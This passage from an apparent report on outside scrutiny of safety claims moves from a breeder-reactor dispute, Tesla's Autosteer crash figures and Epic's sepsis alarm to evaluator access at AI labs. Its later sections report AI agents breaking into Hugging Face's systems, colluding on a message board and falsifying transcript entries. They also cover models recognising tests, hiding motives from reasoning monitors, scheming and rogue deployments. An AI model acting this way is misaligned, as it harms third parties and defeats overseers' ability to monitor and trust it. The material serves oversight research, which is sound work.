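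The two teams reached opposite conclusions, according to the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the report of a second commission that had to judge between them. GRS calculated that the breeder's core was clearly less likely to be destroyed than a water reactor's core was to melt. If the breeder's core were destroyed, GRS expected the reactor vessel or the containment to hold the radioactive material in all but extremely unlikely cases. Benecke's team estimated that the frequency of core destruction, the chance of an explosion beyond the design limit and the resulting harm were all orders of magnitude higher.

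The commission's majority sided with GRS. It accused Benecke's team of relying on fringe opinions and making assumptions that contradicted the plant's design. Specialists at GRS and Karlsruhe had shown by hand calculation that some of the team's results were physically inconsistent. Benecke's team had also left out how often accidents of each size would happen, so nobody could calculate a full risk from its study. The majority also pointed out that both teams had used the same model of an accident's consequences, and that when GRS and Karlsruhe put commonly accepted inputs into it, it gave roughly the level of harm GRS had found. That part of the dispute was therefore about inputs, which outside experts could have examined one by one.

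Five dissenting members pointed out that GRS had analysed an improved version of the reactor rather than the one then going through licensing. Neither team had included sabotage, war or unplanned actions by staff, so the dissenters regarded the probability of an accident as essentially unknown. They gave more weight to the worst possible accident, which they considered much more harmful at the breeder than at a water reactor.

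The arrangements made a fair comparison difficult. Benecke's subcontract came through GRS, and Adolf Birkhofer, who led the GRS study, was supposed to combine both teams' work in a joint final report. He also sat on the commission that judged the two studies. GRS delivered its study in April 1982. Benecke's team, which had started later and needed an extension, delivered its second volume on 13 September, eleven days before the commission finished. Nobody wrote the joint report that the contract required. A list of the assumptions on which the teams differed, showing how each affected the result, would have helped the Bundestag more than a choice between two sets of experts.

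The majority recommended allowing the reactor to start. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, recounts that builders completed the reactor in 1985 but it never received an operating licence, because the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991. The critics wanted this outcome, but there is little sign that their calculation caused it.

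### Tesla's missing miles

In May 2016 a driver died in Florida when his Tesla, with its Autopilot system engaged, drove under a truck crossing the highway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, investigated and reported in January 2017 that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, a part of Autopilot. NHTSA describes Autosteer as detecting lane markings and nearby vehicles to keep the car in its lane. According to Claims Journal (2019), the figure attracted wide attention as an apparent government endorsement of Autopilot.

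NHTSA published neither the crash count nor the mileage behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland firm with no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

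The firm published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had divided the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven before and after Autosteer was installed. It counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, so the rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. The arithmetic was correct, but the mileage totals were unreliable because Tesla had supplied the exact mileage at installation for only 13% of the cars.

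| What Tesla's records gave | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Separate readings before and after installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A reading after installation but none before | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading on either side of installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
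| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but not a single mile. Those crashes could only push the earlier rate up. (The negative mileage in the fifth row arose because NHTSA subtracted some cars' installation readings from a missing final reading, which it treated as zero.)

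The second row has a less obvious gap. Suppose a car's last odometer reading before Autosteer was installed was 2,000 miles and its next was 9,000. Tesla installed Autosteer somewhere in between, but NHTSA counted only the first 2,000 miles as "before" and only the miles beyond 9,000 as "after". It dropped the 7,000 miles in the middle but kept any crash that happened during them. Across the 8,881 cars, the dropped miles came to about 59 million, or 2.6 times the miles NHTSA counted before installation.

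Removing these problems one at a time shows how much of the fall depended on them:

| Calculation | Crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's method, all cars | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Only cars with miles counted on both sides (first two rows above) | 1.05 | 0.94 | −11% |
| The same cars, with the dropped miles split equally between before and after | 0.72 | 0.75 | +4% |
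| Only cars with exact mileage at installation | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |

The equal split is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many of the dropped miles were driven before installation. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the dropped miles were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before installation, which suggests that more than half belong to that period. Assigning more miles to it would lower the pre-installation rate further.

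The 59% rise is not a reliable replacement for the 40% fall. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer who reworked the data in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (2019), put error margins of 0.13 and 0.15 on the last row's two rates. The difference between the rates is a little over twice its own margin, so it is unlikely, though not extremely unlikely, to be due to chance. These cars are also a small and possibly unusual group. Cars wrecked before Autosteer became available never entered the data, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. But some of the earlier miles were driven before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking, which makes that period look more dangerous. The firm's own model oddly showed that cars driven further had fewer crashes, and the firm acknowledged that the data might be too poor to measure Autosteer's effect at all. Bishop adjusted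 the mileage for the full set of cars and concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference, which seems the fairest reading.

Even perfect records would not have shown whether using Autopilot reduced crashes, because NHTSA compared cars before and after Autopilot was installed, whether or not the driver was using it at the time. NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot, so it could not compare them with cars of the same model and year that never had it. Insurance data offer a partial check. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

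NHTSA had begun calling its own analysis "cursory" by May 2018, before it released the data. The two officials responsible did not respond when the firm invited them to discuss its findings, and in February 2019 the agency said only that it was reviewing the report and would comment as appropriate. In December 2023, after a later NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Further crashes prompted that investigation, so the recall is weak evidence that the reanalysis had any effect. By then the original claim had already influenced people, since no one outside could check it for two years.

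### Epic's sepsis alarm

Quality Control Systems had to go to court to get its data, but hospitals that buy prediction software already hold the records they need to test it, even when the vendor keeps the model secret. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors need to treat sepsis quickly, so an early warning could save lives.

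Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, including 2,552 that involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63.

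At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these, 843, involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Doctors were already treating most of the flagged patients who had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, roughly one for every 38 stays flagged.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic and the research team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings may have come after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

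Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. Outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest matched the top of Epic's range. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. One hospital's test could refute a claim that the model worked everywhere, but another hospital could not predict from it how well the model would work there.

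Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained this version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital trains it on local data. These changes address the critics' specific objections, which is better evidence that the critics influenced Epic than the timing alone. Epic may also have had commercial reasons to improve a weak product.

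The new version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above Epic's internal results of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Andrew Wong had also worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes his favourable finding more persuasive.

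False alarms remain common, though the rate depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged during a visit had sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. A nurse who has to respond to each alert will care more about the second figure. The accuracy figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

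By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the new alarm reduces deaths.

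## Access to models, staff and records inside AI companies

Quality Control Systems could sue to get Tesla's mileage data because a government agency held it, and hospitals could test Epic's alarm on their own patients' records. But the best evidence about a frontier model is usually held by its developer, a private company that freedom-of-information laws do not cover. The developer decides what to show outsiders, and that determines which of its claims they can test.

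### From the public product to the company's files

Evaluators need access to the model, information about it and enough time, but they have often had too little of all three, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). For instance, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

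Anyone with an account can check how the public product behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. These tests reveal little about the model's full capabilities, because safeguards hide some of them and usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials. The tests also come too late to influence the release. Account holders must take the company's claims about models it uses only internally entirely on trust.

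A developer can let evaluators query an unreleased model through a programming interface. With this "black-box" access they see the model's answers but not its inner workings. They can test a claim about its abilities while there is still time to delay the launch, but they have to trust that the company will release the same model they tested.

The developer can also switch off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Testing without these safeguards is a much better way to check the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. Comparing the results with those from the safeguarded version also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Evaluators still have to assume that the results reflect the model's full ability.

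When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or be holding back, and its written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, sometimes shows assessors which. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR finding that monitors had an average catch rate of 80% when they could read an AI agent's reasoning, against 52% when they could not. But assessors have to trust that the reasoning reflects what drove the answer. Anthropic has disclosed that, because of a configuration error, it based rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and nobody could discover the error from the reasoning alone.

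"Grey-box" access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. A tester who sees only answers needs hundreds of trials to show that a model rarely picks a dangerous option, but on a multiple-choice question the probabilities can show the rate in a single run. "White-box" access gives evaluators the rest of the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while working), and lets them train the model further. A little training may bring out a hidden ability, so evaluators can test whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it.

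Even complete access to a model leaves claims about the company untested. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. Charnock and colleagues point out that monitoring can cover one category of activity well and still have gaps in another, so to check this figure an outsider would need the logs and the rules for what counts as traffic. Staff can explain practices that nobody wrote down, and assessors can compare their accounts with incident reports and minutes. Assessors must still trust that the files are complete and the staff candid. Employees who know that an assessor is reading a channel may move their conversation elsewhere.

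The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues' January paper proposes a scale in which black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit a step change, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

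### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an assessor may see. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
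- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would take still less for granted, but is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

A favourable report at either of the feasible levels therefore relies on the company being somewhat honest. Low assurance is less of a problem for an unfavourable report, because a company has little reason to fake evidence against itself.

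### Models that recognise a test

The model, as well as the company, may deceive assessors. Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) reports direct evidence that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and detect its purpose. A good result could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it behaved differently because it detected the test.

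Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during training to make the model more capable. Those figures count only what the model wrote, so they could understate how often it recognised a test.

More realistic tests help, but a capable model may still notice that it is being tested, so evaluators ask to see more than its answers. Its reasoning shows when it mentions the test, and its activations might reveal some cases where it notices the test without mentioning it. Versions saved during training are also useful because Apollo has found that scheming, in which a model pretends to follow instructions while pursuing another aim, can increase during training and then stop being visible. Logs of real work show what the model does outside tests.

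Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself. The point about timing is still sound, because a test just before public release cannot prevent harm that the model has already done. But an embedded evaluator could still miss problems by looking in the wrong place.

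### METR's work inside the companies in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use in its public report on the industry. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

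No company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had more power over the evidence, because each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR told readers only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any participant could also leave without announcement before approving its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and dropped out.

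METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The work is still a counter-assessment of the claim that the industry has its internal agents under control, but it is a weaker check on any single company because readers may not be able to tell which company's practices a finding describes.

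METR also sent an employee, David Rein, to work on Anthropic's systems for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration. Rein attacked part of the company's monitoring and security for internal agents, with substantial access to systems and to staff who could answer questions. METR (2026) reported in March that he had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. It also reported that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

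Anthropic fixed one of the problems within 24 hours, an unusually clear case of an outside finding changing a safeguard. METR thought another problem would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This supports having testers work inside the company, since a remote tester with the same skills would probably have missed it. But the exercise covered only some of the company's systems, and those systems change often.

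### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack.

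The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and spoke at some length with nine researchers. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not retrieve it directly from the company's systems.

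The agreement limited them to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want answers to the excluded questions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except a broad description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, whereas the private version had over a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which METR had not seen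 in advance and whose claims it did not check. The public therefore received two accounts, much as the Bundestag had received two reactor studies.

The warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to this investigation. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search mostly finds what the searcher already knows to look for. The investigators did not receive the 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader rule until the third visit. Some of these were also in the first set.

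The investigators then had more material than anyone could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose other copies had taken part in the unsanctioned activity. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. METR also lacked the time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve automated searches through the full set. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the recorded agents had falsified, although METR found only small trials of this.

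The case for access still holds despite these problems, partly because access let the investigators measure some of them. To see how much their dataset was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. That is slightly too confident, because one untraced message in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true figure of about 95%. But the estimate can be checked, and an outsider relying on OpenAI's published account could not have made it.

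Access at OpenAI produced evidence because assessors could ask for more data, test it for gaps and publish the method. A visit that allowed none of those things would mainly lend the developer credibility.

### Who may redact, block or escalate

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to go further. By late September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the company's planned team of embedded assessors "ongoing access", with desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

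Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Much of the answer depends on the agreement each team signs. Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make:

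| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models pursue the intended aims | All three, as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable internal staff |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
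| When to assess | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, before work starts |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
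| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, or a government | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A good result means less if the developer decides when the review happens, because it may invite assessors when it expects to do well. A fixed schedule gives it time to tidy up, and an unannounced visit is hard to combine with vetting and supervised access. Keeping assessors at the company continuously avoids these problems. American regulators already do this in other industries, with at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, however, while AI assessors need the company's permission to be there. Assessors who stay for a long time may also grow close to the company, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere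 review their findings.

Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report that explained how to defeat a safeguard would do harm. Amodei proposed that Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material is the most worrying, because almost anything about how a company trains its models could qualify, and an embarrassing finding often depends on such details.

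Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would tell readers whether a cut affects the conclusions. This helps, but readers must then trust the judgement of an assessor who may want to be invited back. Letting someone else with authority see the full text would be a stronger check. Brundage and colleagues propose sharing unredacted audit reports with company boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

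A veto is more damaging than a redaction right because it can remove the whole report. Some developers might not take part without one, and Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise that would let a company block the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. This is much better than the silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report, which gives readers no reason for suspicion. If readers know that a review took place but see no findings, they can suspect the worst, so the company has a reason to publish mildly bad results. Even so, the paper recommends guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication.

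Assessors need a way to escalate a serious finding when the developer does nothing about it. Charnock and colleagues found no formal route for this in METR's public account of its work at Anthropic, though the company happened to act quickly in that case. They recommend making a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the response. That person may lack the power to impose an expensive fix, or may have reasons to play the finding down, so unresolved concerns should go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer should also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others.

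These routes all stay within the company's own governance. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved cases to eventually go to a government body, with a largely unredacted report, but they expect developers to resist this while participation is voluntary. Until then, the agreement should at least preserve an individual evaluator's right to blow the whistle. An assessor on a short visit may also not learn until its next visit, if there is one, that the company ignored a warning.

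### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' strongest reason for limiting access. Attackers could steal remote assessors' credentials, and deep access could help them copy a model or remove its protections. Having assessors work on site, using company-managed devices and activity logs, reduces that danger, so security is a better argument for controlling where assessors work than for keeping them out. There is a stronger security case for withholding details of the barriers that contain AI agents, because even a written description would help an attacker.

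Developers also worry about trade secrets. An assessor inside the building may overhear conversations, learn how engineers solve problems and later join a competitor. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal something about its size and design. Confidentiality agreements, checks on what leaves the building and cooling-off periods, such as the one-year restriction on certain senior American bank examiners, all help. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

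Hosting assessors takes staff time for vetting, supervision and interviews, and the people who know most are often the busiest, especially after an incident. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden. A missed problem can be much more disruptive. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff time may limit evaluators more than it limits companies, because few organisations can do this work and anyone they embed is unavailable for other tests.

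Developers may also limit access because assessors could find something embarrassing or unlawful. Confidentiality terms do not always protect them. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since an assessment that could not uncover wrongdoing would be of little use. But while access is voluntary, companies that grant it take on a risk that others can avoid by refusing. Illinois's SB 315 reduces that disadvantage by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the audit covers compliance with the statute, a narrower question than how dangerous the models are.

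## Reviewing a developer's own risk report

When a developer has written down why it thinks its models are safe, an outsider can check each part of the argument, as Lewis's group did with the Reactor Safety Study. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It usually accepted the company's overall rating, and its more useful findings were about the reasoning behind that rating.

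### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written in the summer of 2025, assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model would act on its own, against its makers' intentions, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible, and described the report as practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. METR received a draft on 20 August and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October. In the review, METR explains its method in unusual detail.

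The reviewer starts by restating the argument as a list of claims, which makes weak ones easier to spot. METR listed sixteen. Nine were claims that a particular route to catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning a later model's training data, added little risk, and a tenth was that checking those nine routes was enough. Three more were general reasons for confidence: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The rest were conclusions about Opus 4 and about which other models the argument covered.

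For each claim, the reviewer asks which evidence it depends on and whether the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. METR complained that Anthropic often left this unclear. Some of the evidence gave the claims little support. Anthropic had cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. Anthropic had also run trials in which human and AI auditors found bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success is weak evidence that they would notice something rare and subtle.

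The reviewer also looks for threats and explanations that the developer left out, which is where METR's main disagreement arose. Anthropic argued that because Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, a dangerous motive would have shown up in its writing. METR answered that keeping quiet about a motive may not be a complex task. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model can learn to leave the subject out without reasoning about the omission, and it might also learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them. Written reasoning that shows no dangerous motive therefore might not be reassuring, even if Anthropic was right about complex tasks. METR thought such concealment unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and the experience with earlier models. It also thought Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might spoil individual experiments and had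 neglected how it might steer a safety team towards the wrong work.

METR then requested non-public material. It gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and why. METR asked the company to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers. The design is clever, but METR completed only one interview before it published.

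METR followed up on five subjects, and the best result of the review came from its request about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody outside Anthropic could have caught this mistake, and the company had missed it until METR asked. METR also asked about the growth in computing power between models, and Anthropic provided estimates that METR could not verify.

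Finally, the reviewer records whether it agrees with each claim separately from how well the claim is supported, because an overall verdict alone would not show faults in the arguments. METR agreed with fourteen of the sixteen claims and mostly agreed with the other two, about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It found at least one significant fault in the reasoning or evidence behind five claims, but none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

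METR also compared the full report with the public version to assess how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive details without enough public benefit. METR found the cuts small, clearly marked and reasonable, but asked the company to summarise the redacted evidence on how far Opus 4 differed from its predecessor and from Opus 4.1. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

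Anthropic changed its text in response to the reviews, which is the second of the four grades of uptake. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. The drop is a rough measure of the reviews' effect, since METR added some issues along the way and Anthropic resolved others in conversation, but Anthropic confirmed in its own report that the reviews had led to edits. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker said, accurately, that METR had disagreed on some details and agreed that the risk was very low. However, METR's agreement relied on Opus 4 being too weak to do much harm, a reason that would stop applying as models improved.

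### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found the argument less convincing than before because it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

METR disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests and audits Anthropic used to look for bad behaviour. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. Each missed case is evidence that the tests have gaps, even if the behaviour isn't dangerous in itself, and METR had the impression that there might be similar behaviour nobody had found yet.

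METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent or obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, where a model would have different opportunities and the public would not see the result. Relying on it also means that part of the case for the model's safety did not exist when Anthropic released it.

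METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published a review of each with an appendix on the differences. It advised readers to rely on the review of the February version, because that review covers the report as METR first received it. This advice is sound, because if an assessor publishes only a review of the corrected text, the developer gets credit for an argument the assessor helped to write, and readers can't see how well the company reasoned on its own. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March version, so the review again led to a change in the text.

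In May, METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and reached its harshest verdict. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. METR did not think the chapter adequately supported this conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

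Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR objected to the number of respondents, the coarse answer choices and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The number of respondents matters because, if a random sample of fifteen employees answered and none thought the model could do a researcher's job, up to 18% of all staff could still think it could. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". This would be trivial in a large poll, but in a small one that relies on a unanimous result, it hides from readers that the result was incomplete.

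The chapter also left out a threat. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, and METR replied that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously long before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating that work in any of them. A developer can reach the right conclusion through poor reasoning, as Rasmussen's team may have done about reactors. The reasoning still matters in a risk report because the company will probably use the same method on the next model, for which the answer may be different.

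METR expected Anthropic to revise this chapter too, so the immediate result of the review would be a change to the report's text. The review may have had a deeper effect on the next report, in August, which addressed partial automation by estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That answers METR's objection in substance, but by then the models were doing so much of the company's work that Anthropic could hardly have avoided the subject.

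### The misalignment chapter and the right to veto

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced better access for outside evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

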